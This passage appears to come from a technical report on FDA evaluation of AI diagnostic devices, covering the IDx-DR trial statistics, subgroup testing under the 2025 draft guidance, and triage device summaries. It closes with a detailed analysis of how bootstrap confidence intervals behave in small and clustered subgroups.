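Later trials of similar devices handled the figures differently. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, tested a successor to IDx-DR that works with a cheaper handheld camera. They give the FDA's thresholds as 80% for both sensitivity and specificity, then subtract margins of 5 and 2.5 points respectively. This gives 75% and 77.5%, the same null values as in 2018. The successor's sensitivity, measured per eye, was 79.6%, with a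 lower bound of 75.1%. It passed on sensitivity because the lower bound was above 75%, although the point estimate was below 80%.

Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, report on a competing system, AEYE-DS, with performance goals of 82% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity. In its first trial, the lower confidence bounds were 83.3% and 88.2%, so the system would have passed a gate that applied the goals to the bounds. It could do so with far fewer diseased participants than the IDx-DR trial had because its observed sensitivity, 93%, was much further above the goal than IDx-DR's was.

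### Recruiting extra high-risk patients

Partway through the IDx-DR trial, the clinics began seeking out people with poorly controlled blood sugar, who are more likely to have retinopathy. This practice, called enrichment, supplied 319 of the 819 people analysed. Of those 319, 101 (32%) had retinopathy, compared with 97 (19%) of the 500 recruited without enrichment. Had the whole trial been recruited without enrichment, the same number of people would have included about 159 cases instead of 198.

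A higher share of diseased participants does not in itself change sensitivity, which counts only those who have the disease, but a different mix of mild and severe cases can change it. The definition of the disease starts at level 35 on the retinopathy grading scale, and IDx-DR found everyone at level 43 or higher. If enrichment brought in more severe cases, it probably raised the measured sensitivity above what an ordinary clinic would see. Blood sugar had no significant effect on sensitivity in the trial, which is mildly reassuring, but Abràmoff and colleagues do not give separate sensitivities for the two kinds of recruit.

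The two official accounts disagree on whether the 87.2% is corrected for enrichment. The FDA describes it as corrected in the decision summary, according to Innolitics' entry. Abràmoff and colleagues write that they planned no such correction for sensitivity, and the arithmetic supports them. They used the Firth adjustment, a correction for small samples that in this simple case adds half a person each to the cases found and the cases missed. That gives 173.5 out of 199, or 87.2%, which accounts for the entire difference from the observed 87.4%.

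The researchers did correct the specificity. The observed figure was 89.5% for all participants, and the corrected estimate for people recruited in the ordinary way was 90.7%. These figures imply a specificity of about 87% among the 218 enriched participants without the disease, perhaps because more of them had mild retinopathy that the system mistook for something worse. The observed and corrected estimates both have lower bounds above 82.5%, so the correction did not affect the outcome.

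### Patients without a result

Of the 892 people who completed the trial, 73 are missing from the main results. The reading centre could not grade 40 of them, and IDx-DR rejected the images of the other 33 as too poor to analyse. Ten of those 33 had the disease. Counting all ten as misses lowers sensitivity to 173 of 208, or 83%, with an exact lower bound of about 77%, which is still above 75%.

When the developer submitted an updated version in 2022, it reanalysed the trial with slightly different counts. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* reproduces the figures, which include 31 people with unreadable images, five of whom had the disease. With those five counted as misses, sensitivity is 85.2% and the lower bound is 79.6%.

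However, counting an unreadable image as a missed case is harsh, because the FDA's instructions are to retest such patients or refer them to an eye specialist. If every unreadable result leads to a referral, the five diseased patients count as found, and the 26 healthy ones, who make an unnecessary trip, count as false alarms. Sensitivity is then 87.7% and specificity 85.9%.

The 2022 submission also shows how a quality filter can raise a score. The new version rejected the images of 41 people, while the old version had rejected those of 31. The new version found 171 diseased patients, two fewer than the old version had found among the same people. Its reported sensitivity still rose from 87.4% to 87.7%, because the denominator included three fewer diseased patients. With unreadable images counted as misses, sensitivity fell from 85.2% to 84.2%. These differences are tiny, and the FDA accepted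 the two versions as equivalent, but a gate based only on readable images would have wrongly ranked the new version higher.

The 40 people without a grade from the reading centre are harder to account for because nobody knows whether they had the disease. Abràmoff and colleagues assumed that IDx-DR was wrong about every one of them. Sensitivity dropped to 80.7%, with an interval from 76.7% to 84.2%, and they concluded that the system would still have passed. That interval looks too narrow. A sensitivity of 80.7% implies about 214 diseased participants, and an ordinary binomial interval for that many people has a lower bound of almost exactly 75%, so in this very unlikely worst case the system could have either passed or failed.

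### Age, sex, race and ethnicity

Abràmoff and colleagues tested whether age, sex, race, ethnicity, blood sugar, clouding of the lens or clinic affected the results. None had a significant effect on sensitivity. Specificity was higher in people over 65 (p = 0.030), which the researchers attribute to younger retinas producing reflections that resemble signs of disease. That may be right, but testing seven factors on two measures gives about an even chance of at least one significant result by luck. The FDA concluded that the device performed well across the range of participants.

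Neither the FDA nor the researchers published the sensitivity in any of these groups or the number of people with the disease in each. The number of people analysed in each group is available, so one can estimate whether a group could have passed on its own. The table assumes that 24% of each group had the disease, as in the whole trial, and uses the exact confidence bound at the trial's one-sided 2.5% level.

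| Group | People analysed | Expected cases | Cases to find for a bound above 75% | Cases to find for a bound above 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 523 | 126 | 105 | 116 |
| Aged 65 or over | 253 | 61 | 53 | 58 |
| Black | 231 | 56 | 49 | 53 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 134 | 32 | 30 | 32 |
| Asian | 12 | 3 | Cannot pass | Cannot pass |

If the true sensitivity were 87.4% in every group, the lower confidence bound would clear 75% about 93% of the time for White participants, roughly 60% of the time for older participants and for Black participants, and about 21% of the time for Hispanic participants. It could not clear 75% for Asian participants, because they had fewer than 13 cases, the minimum needed even if the system makes no errors. It would probably clear 75% for both men and women, who had around 100 cases each. Every group in the table would have less than a 10% chance of clearing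 85%.

Finding no significant difference between groups is much weaker evidence than a confidence bound for each group. If sensitivity had been 77% in Hispanic participants and 87% in everyone else, a standard comparison of the two groups would have detected the gap only about a third of the time. *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare* (2023) holds that developers must evaluate a tool in relevant subgroups as well as in aggregate, and cites the trial's findings on race, ethnicity and sex. The trial examined these groups, but it had too few cases in most of them to establish how well the system worked.

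Some groups were also more likely than others to be missing from the main results. Of the 265 Black participants who completed the trial, 34 (13%) are missing, compared with 39 of the other 627 (6%). Comparing Black participants directly with everyone else gives a p-value of about 0.001. Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference in race between the people they analysed and those they could not, but their table has nine race categories, most of them nearly empty, and a test across all nine could easily miss a difference in one. People aged 65 or over were about twice as likely as younger people to be missing, probably in part because clouded lenses make the eye harder to photograph.

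### The rule that followed

The FDA's decision created a new category of device, retinal diagnostic software, and set requirements for every later product in it. These are now in 21 CFR 886.1100, under *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices* in the eCFR. Developers must report sensitivity, specificity and the predictive values, and the analysis "must provide confidence intervals for each performance metric". The regulation sets no minimum for these metrics or their lower confidence bounds, and it does not require results by subgroup. The FDA's later guidance for AI devices in general addresses both points more fully.

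The regulation also covers studies that take several samples from one patient, where the analysis "must not assume statistical independence without adequate justification". The IDx-DR trial avoided this problem by giving each person a single result, based on the worse eye. EyeArt, which the FDA cleared in 2020, reports on each eye separately, so the two results from one patient are not independent.

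EyeArt's developer, Eyenuk, therefore computed most of its intervals by resampling whole patients. This method failed in the group that best matched ordinary primary care, 45 people recruited without enrichment. EyeArt found all 11 diseased eyes in that group, and resampling a perfect score always gives a perfect score, so the interval ran from 100% to 100%. According to the filing reproduced by Innolitics, Eyenuk instead used a Wilson interval, with a lower bound of 74.1%, and noted that this method ignores the link between a patient's two eyes. The 11 eyes could have come from as few as six people. If each person's two eyes always gave the same result, the evidence would be equivalent to six successes in six trials, and the Wilson lower bound would be 61%.

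## The FDA's general rule for AI devices: bounds for the whole, description for subgroups

The criteria for IDx-DR applied to one product. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), draft guidance issued in January 2025, covers all medical devices that contain AI. It recommends testing the device as a whole against a confidence bound, but for subgroups it mostly recommends that developers report results.

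### Routes to market and the force of guidance

The FDA puts devices into three classes by risk, and the class largely decides what a developer must prove before selling one. Most AI devices are in the middle-risk class and reach the market through the 510(k) process, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The developer must show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. A low- or moderate-risk device of a new kind, as IDx-DR was, can take the De Novo route instead. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence. By June 2026 the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI devices.

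Guidance describes what the FDA expects to see in these applications, but it is not law. The word "should" marks a recommendation, and a developer may take any other approach that satisfies the statutes and regulations. This guidance is a draft, which carries even less weight, and its pages are marked "Not for Implementation".

### The bound for the whole device

For diagnostic devices, the FDA describes a test like the one IDx-DR passed, which compares the lower confidence limit with a performance goal set before the study. The developer justifies the goal using the medical literature or earlier studies and plans a sample large enough for adequate statistical power. A point estimate above the goal is generally not enough. Secondary measures can inform the decision as part of the overall evidence.

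The draft contains no general performance goal, so how strict the gate is depends on the figure that the developer proposes and the reviewers accept. It also depends on what the study tests. For software that helps doctors interpret images, the main evidence is typically a reader study, which compares doctors' performance with and without the software. More autonomous devices need more evidence of how the software performs on its own.

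### Subgroups: analysis without a threshold

The FDA warns that a good overall result can hide poor performance in some subgroups. It asks developers to plan analyses by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease characteristics, hospital and equipment (such as camera brand). Where relevant, they should also examine device settings and user skill. A developer without demographic data should explain why and say how it has controlled the resulting risk.

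The standard of proof for subgroups is much lower than for the whole device. If a developer makes a specific performance claim about a subgroup, the FDA asks for a statistically significant result and enough patients for adequate statistical power. Without such a claim, the developer need only try to include "reasonable numbers of patients" so that the results have some meaning. The draft does not specify those numbers or the level of performance the subgroup must reach.

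This rule gives developers a reason to avoid specific claims about subgroups. A developer must prove 90% sensitivity in women over 65 if it wants to advertise that figure, but not if it says only that the device is for adults, even though doctors will use the device on women over 65 either way. An indication for all adults implies that the device works in each large group of adults, but the draft does not count that implication as a specific claim.

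The FDA notes that poor performance could make a device unsafe for a subgroup, which may narrow the population it is intended for. But reviewers make that judgement after seeing the results, whereas a deployment gate fixes its threshold beforehand. In effect, the FDA gates the device as a whole and reviews the subgroups, which is weaker than requiring every subgroup to pass.

### Fixing the plan and hiding the test data

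A confidence bound limits false releases only if the developer can't adjust the test after seeing the results. The FDA therefore wants the hypotheses, success criteria, sample size and subgroup analyses in writing before the validation study begins, even if the study uses archived images. Developers should explain any departure from the plan and justify any repeated test. They should also say which version of the software they tested and how it differs from the version they will sell.

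The statistical plan should address multiplicity, the problem that more tests create more chances to succeed by luck. The FDA prescribes no method, and whether a correction is needed depends on the rule for success. If a device must pass on both sensitivity and specificity, the second requirement cannot make a false release more likely, so no correction is needed. But if a developer runs ten independent subgroup tests at the 2.5% level and makes a claim about each subgroup that passes, the chance of at least one false claim can reach about 22%.

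Masking means keeping information from people who could use it, even unintentionally, to influence the result. Whoever operates the device should not know the correct diagnosis, and the experts who establish the diagnosis should not see the device's output. The developers should not have access to the test data while building the model. In general, the test cases should also come from different hospitals than the training cases, and the FDA suggests at least three US sites in different regions. A model can learn the quirks of one hospital's scanners or patients, and test cases from the same hospital would not reveal the problem.

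### Quality filters that discard hard cases

A quality filter that rejects hard cases can raise measured sensitivity, as in the earlier example of the rarer scanner. The FDA illustrates this danger with two hypothetical devices, A and B, that use phone cameras to detect a skin disease. Both use the same diagnostic model, but A appears more accurate because its filter rejects more images, some of which may be clear but hard to diagnose.

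In the scanner example, the subgroup's lower bound still blocked release, but a filter that rejects images can also help a device pass. Suppose that 200 patients in the test have the disease and the model finds 162 of them. Device B accepts every image, so its sensitivity is 162 out of 200, or 81%. Device A rejects 20 images, all from patients whose disease the model would have missed, so its sensitivity is 162 out of 180, or 90%. The lower bounds are about 75% for B and 85% for A. If the lower bound must exceed 80%, A passes and B fails, although both find the same 162 patients.

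The FDA recommends checking how many images the filter rejects and whether they include difficult cases, as well as running the worst-case analysis. In that analysis A's sensitivity also drops to 81%, and both devices fail. But the FDA presents this as good practice and does not say that the worst-case figure must clear the goal. A developer could use the 85% bound to pass and report the worst-case figure alongside it. Making the worst case the primary analysis would prevent this, though it can be too harsh, as it was for IDx-DR.

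### What triage devices report

Radiology triage software flags scans that may show an urgent condition so that a specialist reads them sooner. The FDA's (2018) special controls for this type of device are binding, unlike guidance. The labelling must give test results with their statistical uncertainty and summarise them by relevant confounders, such as disease stage and imaging equipment. This labelling clause sets no minimum performance for any subgroup.

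CXRDetectAI, which the FDA cleared in July 2026, flags chest X-rays that may show a pneumothorax or a pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). Its manufacturer, Neurocareai, tested it on 839 stored X-rays. According to the FDA's summary (2026), the lower bounds for sensitivity and specificity had to exceed 80% for each condition. All four did, and the lowest was 91.5%. These criteria applied to the overall study population, and the device performed much worse in some subgroups.

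| Condition and group | Measure | Observed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, all patients | Specificity | 93.8% | 91.5% to 95.6% |
| Effusion, medical device in the image | Specificity | 74.8% | 65.8% to 82.4% |
| Effusion, Fujifilm equipment | Specificity | 81.0% | 69.1% to 89.8% |
| Pneumothorax, all patients | Sensitivity | 97.4% | 94.0% to 99.1% |
| Pneumothorax, Black patients | Sensitivity | 85.7% | 42.1% to 99.6% |

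The summary gives effusion results for 41 overlapping subgroups. In 23 of them, the lower bound for sensitivity, specificity or both was below 80%, so CXRDetectAI would have failed a gate that applied the same criterion to each subgroup. Most of these failures are weak evidence that the software performs poorly, because the observed sensitivity and specificity were both above 80% in 21 of the 23, and many of the groups were very small.

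The X-rays that showed medical devices are a more serious problem. The published percentages imply that 115 of the 592 X-rays without an effusion showed such devices, and that these accounted for 29 of the 37 false alarms. Specificity on the other 477 was about 98%. The overall specificity of 93.8% therefore doesn't describe performance on either group well, and it would be lower in a hospital where more X-rays show medical devices.

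The manufacturer attributes the false alarms to hardware that resembles disease, and points out that a clinician still interprets every image. This defence is reasonable for a triage tool, because the main effect of a false alarm is to move other patients back in the queue. It is less convincing for an intensive care unit where most patients have tubes or wires. There the software would flag about a quarter of the patients without an effusion, so a flag would be less useful for deciding who needs attention first.

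The pneumothorax result for Black patients comes from 17 people, seven of whom had the condition, and CXRDetectAI detected six of those seven cases. Its AUC in this group was 0.850, compared with 0.979 overall, but the confidence interval ran from 0.591 to 1. The manufacturer calls the result "statistically fragile" and argues that a systematic bias would also have affected the effusion results, which were good for the same 17 people.

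The data are too thin to establish a disparity or rule one out. The effusion comparison rests on five patients with effusion, and a model can be biased on one condition without being biased on another. Even if the software had found all seven pneumothoraces, the lower confidence bound on sensitivity would have been only 59%. The manufacturer attributed weak results in small subgroups to their size and those in larger subgroups to features of the images. Either explanation may be right, but because no threshold was set in advance, no subgroup result had to count as a failure.

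Other summaries contain less detail. BriefCase-Triage, made by Aidoc, flags blood clots in the lungs on scans taken for other reasons. Its 2025 summary on the FDA website lists a goal of 80% for both sensitivity and specificity, and lower bounds of 87.5% and 87.3% respectively. Aidoc also chose four alternative settings that favour one measure while keeping the lower bound for the other at 80% or more. The summary gives the number of patients by sex and by scanner manufacturer, but doesn't break down the results by either.

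Aidoc's device would probably have met a separate requirement for each sex. The test included 113 women and 126 men with clots. If the device was as sensitive in each sex as it was overall, the lower bound for women alone would exceed 80% more than nine times in ten, and the bound for men would do so even more often. A separate requirement for each scanner brand would have been harder to meet. Of the 498 cases, 97 came from Philips scanners, and about 47 of those would have had clots at the overall rate. With that many, the lower bound for an equally sensitive device would exceed 80% slightly less than half the time.

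The summary for Annalise Enterprise (FDA, 2025) describes 3,252 test X-rays by sex, age, race, ethnicity and equipment but reports accuracy only by condition. An earlier Annalise product did well on patients without chest drains in the study by Seah and colleagues, but the 2025 summary has no separate figure for those patients. It addresses one weakness with a warning in the indications for use that specificity for pleural effusion may be lower in patients with scarring or thickening around the lungs. In its draft, the FDA cautions that disclosing a significant risk to a subgroup may not be enough to control it.

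A public summary is much shorter than the application behind it, so reviewers may have seen subgroup results that these summaries leave out. Published research adds little. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched for trials and publications on every AI device authorised up to December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices were linked to registered prospective trials, and 12 had peer-reviewed publications. Most studies were observational, with small, homogeneous groups of patients and limited subgroup analyses. These figures do not show what share of the FDA's own summaries report results by subgroup.

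### Cost, access and the case for a stricter rule

Requiring every subgroup to pass would make some studies impractical. The IDx-DR trial probably had only about three Asian participants with the disease. For a rare condition in a small population, there may not be enough patients to study. Delay also harms patients the device would have helped, including those in the subgroups the rule is meant to protect. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents device makers among other businesses, makes a similar argument in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), about a discussion paper on generative AI that the FDA (2026) published in August. The Chamber warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay access to useful tools and discourage investment.

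The cost argument is strongest for trials that have to recruit and examine new patients. It is weaker when developers test software on stored images, as all three triage companies did. Suppose CXRDetectAI's true sensitivity for pneumothorax in Black patients is 97%, close to its overall result. A test with 34 such cases would have about a 92% chance of producing an exact lower confidence bound above 80%. Neurocareai's test had seven. If it collected more X-rays with the same proportion of these cases, it would need about 4,100 in total to reach 34, but it could instead select the missing 27 from an archive. The main obstacle would be records that omit race, which was unknown for roughly two-thirds of the patients in its test.

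The lighter rule also produces figures that doctors can't use. Learning that the software found six of seven cases in Black patients gives a doctor no good reason either to trust it or to avoid it. Such a figure may be the best available for groups too rare to test, but developers often already have enough cases to apply a threshold for women and men, or for X-rays that show medical hardware. The FDA has proposed a limit for subgroups in its separate draft on pulse oximeters.

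### Where the draft stands

The FDA invited comments on the AI draft for 90 days. McCarty (2025) reported in *Device makers wary of FDA guidance for AI-enabled software functions* that two large trade associations had called the draft at least partly redundant with existing guidance. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* included the final version on the B-list, which was for documents the agency would publish if resources permitted.

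On 1 October 2026, the FDA made the final guidance one of its top priorities for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). It took comments on the list of priorities until 30 November. It had not published the final guidance by early December, so the rule on subgroup power could still change. The Congressional Research Service notes that several types of AI radiology device had been under consideration for exemption from 510(k) premarket review. If they were exempted, their makers would not have to submit a 510(k) application, so the FDA would not check even the overall bound before sale.

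## Bootstrap intervals and how they behave in small subgroups

Wilson and exact bounds work for proportions such as sensitivity, because the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution. Many gates use measures that are not simple proportions, such as AUC, which compares every diseased patient with every healthy one, and F1, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity. The usual way to put an interval around such a measure is the bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979. It estimates uncertainty by resampling the test data, and it needs only a program that calculates the measure. In small subgroups, however, its lower bound is often too high, so a gate that relies on it can release systems it should block.

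### Resampling the test set

Suppose a subgroup has 60 patients and a developer wants an interval for the model's AUC. The algorithm, as Hesterberg (2014) sets it out in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, has four steps:

1. Draw 60 patients at random from the 60, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all. Each patient brings along both the model's score and the correct diagnosis.
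2. Calculate the AUC of this resample.
3. Repeat the first two steps 10,000 times.
4. Sort the 10,000 results. The middle 95% of them form the interval. For a one-sided 95% lower bound, take the value that 5% of the results fall below.

The developer cannot draw thousands of new test sets from the population, so they resample the existing one instead. Resamples vary around the test set roughly as test sets vary around the population.

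Only the second step changes for F1, a median error or the lowest score in any subgroup. The calculation takes at most a few seconds for typical medical test sets, according to André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*. More resamples make the interval more stable but add no information about patients outside the test set.

### Four ways to read the resamples

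The interval in step 4 is the percentile interval. Several alternatives exist because the resampled scores can be off-centre, lopsided or too tightly bunched.

The basic interval, which André and colleagues trace to a 1981 paper by Efron, reflects the percentile interval around the observed score. If θ̂ is the observed score and q₂.₅ and q₉₇.₅ are the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the resampled scores, it runs

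from 2θ̂ − q₉₇.₅ to 2θ̂ − q₂.₅

Reflecting the bootstrap percentile interval around the observed score corrects for simple bias. If the resampled scores average two points below the observed score, the method assumes that the observed score is also two points below the truth and shifts the interval up. When the scores are skewed, the reflection makes the interval longer on the wrong side. Hesterberg calls the method "almost the worst of everything" and advises against using it in practice.

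Efron's bias-corrected and accelerated interval (BCa), from 1987, keeps the resampled scores where they are but reads off different percentiles. For the lower end of a 95% interval, it replaces 2.5% with

α₁ = Φ( z₀ + (z₀ − 1.96) / (1 − a(z₀ − 1.96)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The bias term z₀ depends on the share of resampled scores at or below the observed one. The acceleration term a corrects for skewness, and the software estimates it by leaving out one case at a time and recalculating the score. When both terms are zero, α₁ is 2.5% and BCa gives the percentile interval.

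The studentised interval, or bootstrap-t, allows for the fact that a small sample can misjudge its own spread. For each resample it divides the deviation from the observed score by that resample's standard error:

t* = (θ* − θ̂) / S*

The lower end of the bootstrap t interval is θ̂ minus the 97.5th percentile of t* times the standard error of the original sample. In Hesterberg's simulations with strongly skewed data, this interval needed about 101 cases before the miss rate on each side was between 2.25% and 2.75%, close to the intended 2.5%. The percentile interval needed about 2,400 cases, and the basic interval more than 8,000.

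Those simulations concerned the mean, and the ranking of methods changes with the measure. *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* (2025) also finds that the studentised interval is long but comes close to its stated coverage, while BCa often falls far short. *Quantifying Uncertainty* (2024) tabulates earlier simulations, whose results are mixed. BCa was slightly better than the percentile method in one study of means, but a study of correlations found that it did poorly with small samples.

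For a proportion, nobody needs to run the simulation, because the number correct in a resample is itself binomial. If a model finds 18 of 20 diseased cases, each of the 20 draws has a 90% chance of being a correct one. The methods then give these lower ends for a two-sided 95% interval:

| Method | Lower end for 18 of 20 |
|---|---|
| Basic bootstrap | 80% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 75% |
| BCa bootstrap | 70% or 75%, depending on how the software counts ties |
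| Studentised bootstrap | None |
| Wilson | 69.9% |
| Exact | 68.3% |

The studentised method fails because about 12% of resamples contain no errors. These resamples have a standard error of zero, so t* is infinite and the lower end of the interval is minus infinity. The percentile and basic lower bounds are well above the exact one, so a gate that uses them could pass a model that the exact bound would fail.

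### Resampling patients, not images

The bootstrap assumes that the draws are independent. *Masked complex non-decimated wavelet features for patient-level classification of contrast-enhanced mammography* (2026) points out that images of one patient share anatomy, disease and camera position. Each resample should therefore draw whole patients, with all their images. *ObGynLongBench* (2026), a benchmark of clinical decisions, uses this method. Patients contribute different numbers of cases, so the total varies between resamples, and each resample's number of correct cases has to be divided by its own total.

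The design effect measures how much the clustering costs. With m images per patient and a correlation of ρ between the results for two images of the same patient, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With five images per patient and a correlation of 0.5 between them, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, and the standard error by √3, or about 1.7.

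Suppose a test has 500 images from 100 diseased patients, and the model flags 465 of the images, or 93%. Treating the images as independent gives a Wilson lower bound of 90.4%, which passes a 90% threshold. With a design effect of 3, the 500 images carry as much information as about 167 independent ones, so the bound drops to 88.1% and the model fails.

Taking more images of the same patients adds little precision. If images from the same patient have a correlation of 0.5, five images from each of 100 patients give about the same precision as 167 independent images, and fifty from each give about the same as 196. The limit is 200 however many images are taken, and only recruiting more patients can raise it.

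Published test sets often have this structure. The 681 colonoscopy images in *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* (2026) form 273 clusters of related video frames. The study's main intervals come from resampling images, and a second set, used as a check, comes from resampling whole clusters.

Resampling clusters can still produce intervals that miss the true score too often, as Qiu (2026) found on language model benchmarks in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*. One benchmark, GSM-Symbolic, contains many variants of each school maths question. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 different templates, the model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. When the 100 problems came from only ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. Intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score 51% of the time instead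 of the intended 95%. Resampling whole templates raised this to 85%.

The problem gets worse as the number of clusters shrinks. Qiu tested samples of 40 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks drawn from 12 software repositories. Resampling whole repositories gave 91% coverage when the tasks came from eight repositories, 53% when they came from two, and 0% when they came from one. With one repository, every resample contains the same 40 tasks, so the interval has zero width. A medical subgroup with 40 images from two patients would have much the same problem.

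Qiu corrects for this by estimating the correlation from other data and widening the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. For the ten-template samples, this raised the standard error from 3.4 points to 9.4, close to the measured 9.2. Coverage on the concentrated samples rose to between 93% and 98%. The correction worked less well for a score that counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds, with coverage as low as 76%. A developer with a small medical subgroup could likewise estimate the correlation from the whole test set, if results cluster within patients to a similar degree in both.

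### When every resample is perfect

If a model gets 20 out of 20 cases right, every bootstrap resample also contains 20 correct answers. All 10,000 scores are 100%, and so is the bootstrap lower bound. The exact one-sided 95% lower bound is 0.05^(1/20), or 86.1%. EyeArt's developer had the same problem with 11 diseased eyes.

Other versions of the bootstrap don't help when the observed rate is 100%. The basic interval still runs from 100% to 100%, BCa's correction terms are undefined, and the studentised version divides by zero. AUC has the same problem when a model gives every diseased patient in a subgroup a higher score than every healthy one, because every resample that contains both kinds of patient then has an AUC of 1.

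A Bayesian interval avoids the collapse. It starts from a prior, an assumption made before the test about which true rates are plausible, and updates it with the results. If the prior treats every rate as equally likely, the updated distribution after s correct answers and f errors is Beta(1 + s, 1 + f), and its 5th percentile is a lower bound. The table compares one-sided 95% bounds after an error-free test.

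| Cases, all correct | Bootstrap | Wilson | Bayesian | Exact | Chance of a perfect score if the true rate is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 64.9% | 60.7% | 54.9% | 59% |
| 10 | 100% | 78.7% | 76.2% | 74.1% | 35% |
| 20 | 100% | 88.1% | 86.7% | 86.1% | 12% |
| 30 | 100% | 91.7% | 90.8% | 90.5% | 4% |
| 50 | 100% | 94.9% | 94.3% | 94.2% | 0.5% |

The last column shows the effect on a gate with a 90% threshold. If the subgroup has ten cases, a model whose true rate is just below 90% will pass a bootstrap gate at least 35% of the time. As with a point-estimate gate, a model below the threshold is therefore more likely to pass when the test is small.

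The problem is smaller but remains when the sample contains a few errors. If a model gets 98 of 100 cases right, the lower end of the two-sided 95% percentile interval is 95%, compared with about 93% for both the Wilson and exact intervals. A model whose true rate is just under 95% gets 98 or more right about 12% of the time. A gate that requires the percentile bootstrap's lower bound to be at least 95% would therefore release that model about five times as often as the intended 2.5%.

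### The worst subgroup and the missing cases

If a developer bootstraps the lowest subgroup score and gates on the result, the observed score tends to be below the lowest true rate, because the minimum favors subgroups that scored low by chance. For example, if ten subgroups each have 50 diseased patients and the model's true sensitivity is 90% in all of them, the lowest observed sensitivity will average about 83%.

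Bootstrapping biases the minimum downward a second time, because each resample adds new noise to scores that are already noisy. The lowest resampled sensitivity averages about 80%, so the percentile method would block many good models. The basic method would correctly raise the estimate, but only from 83% to about 2 × 83 − 80 = 86%. If one subgroup is much worse than the rest, the bias almost disappears, because the same subgroup has the lowest sensitivity in every resample. The right correction therefore depends on how close together the true rates are, which the developer doesn't know. BCa has a further difficulty when one subgroup is clearly the worst. Leaving out a case from any other subgroup doesn't change the minimum, so the acceleration term depends only on the worst subgroup's cases.

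A simpler method is to calculate an exact lower bound for each subgroup and compare the lowest bound with the threshold. If a subgroup's true performance is below the threshold, the model can pass only if that subgroup's bound is above its true performance, which happens at most 5% of the time with one-sided 95% bounds.

Resampling the whole test set at once can also leave out a small subgroup. If 5 of 1,000 patients belong to it, a resample has a 0.7% chance of containing none of them and about a 12% chance of containing two or fewer. Hesterberg warns of the same problem in regression, where a resample can omit a category with five observations or include too few of them for a sensible estimate. Resampling separately within each subgroup keeps the group sizes fixed.

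Resampling cannot produce a kind of case that the test set lacks. Suppose a rare form of a disease accounts for 2% of cases, and the model always misses it. A random test set of 100 diseased patients has a 13% chance of including none with the rare form. If the model finds all 100, the bootstrap lower bound on sensitivity is 100%, whereas the exact one-sided 95% bound is 97.0%, which is low enough to allow for the 2% of cases the model misses. But the exact bound covers only cases that the sampling could have picked, so if the test images all came from hospitals that never see the rare form, it does not account for those cases either.

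### Experiments on coverage

Until recently, medical imaging researchers seldom reported intervals. In *Confidence intervals uncovered*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2024) examined all 221 papers on segmentation, the task of outlining organs or tumours, from a leading 2023 conference and found that only one gave confidence intervals. They reconstructed intervals for the 77 papers that contained enough information, using the Dice score, which measures the overlap between the model's outline and an expert's on a scale from 0 to 1. The median interval was 0.03 wide, three times the median gap between the best and second-best methods. This shows that the published averages were less certain than the claims based on them implied. The leading methods may still have been better than their rivals, because two methods tested on the same images can differ reliably even when their separate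 intervals overlap.

André and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, then measured how often the intervals contain the true performance. This coverage is hard to check on real data, where the true performance is unknown, so they built artificial populations from real results. They fitted a smooth distribution to the results of 19 trained models on each of 24 medical imaging tasks, one distribution per model and task. From each distribution they typically drew 10,000 test sets of every size from 10 to 250, calculated the intervals and counted how many contained the known true value.

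With ten cases, the Wilson interval for accuracy had median coverage close to the intended 95%, compared with 91% for the percentile bootstrap and 88% for BCa. The differences were small beyond about 25 cases. For the average Dice score with ten cases, t intervals had 92.5% coverage and the bootstrap methods had 88% to 89%.

The choice of performance measure affected coverage as much as the choice of interval method. The percentile bootstrap needed about 50 cases to reach 94% coverage for accuracy, but about 150 for balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy within each class. Small classes explain much of the difference, since a test set of 150 may contain only a handful of cases from the rarest class. With 50 cases, all the severe failures for accuracy and 18 of 23 for balanced accuracy occurred on tasks with unequal class sizes. Subgroups in a medical test often have the same imbalance,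 with many healthy patients and few diseased ones.

André and colleagues found the percentile method the most robust overall and the basic method the worst in most settings. BCa failed badly for the median, and its coverage got worse as the sample grew. This failure occurs with measures that stay the same when one case is removed. BCa is nonetheless the default in SciPy, a widely used Python library.

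An interval with good coverage can still be too wide to be useful. The classification measures typically needed about 250 cases for an interval 0.1 wide, which would put the lower end roughly 0.05 below the observed score. The intervals for AUC were still wider than 0.05 with 1,000 cases.

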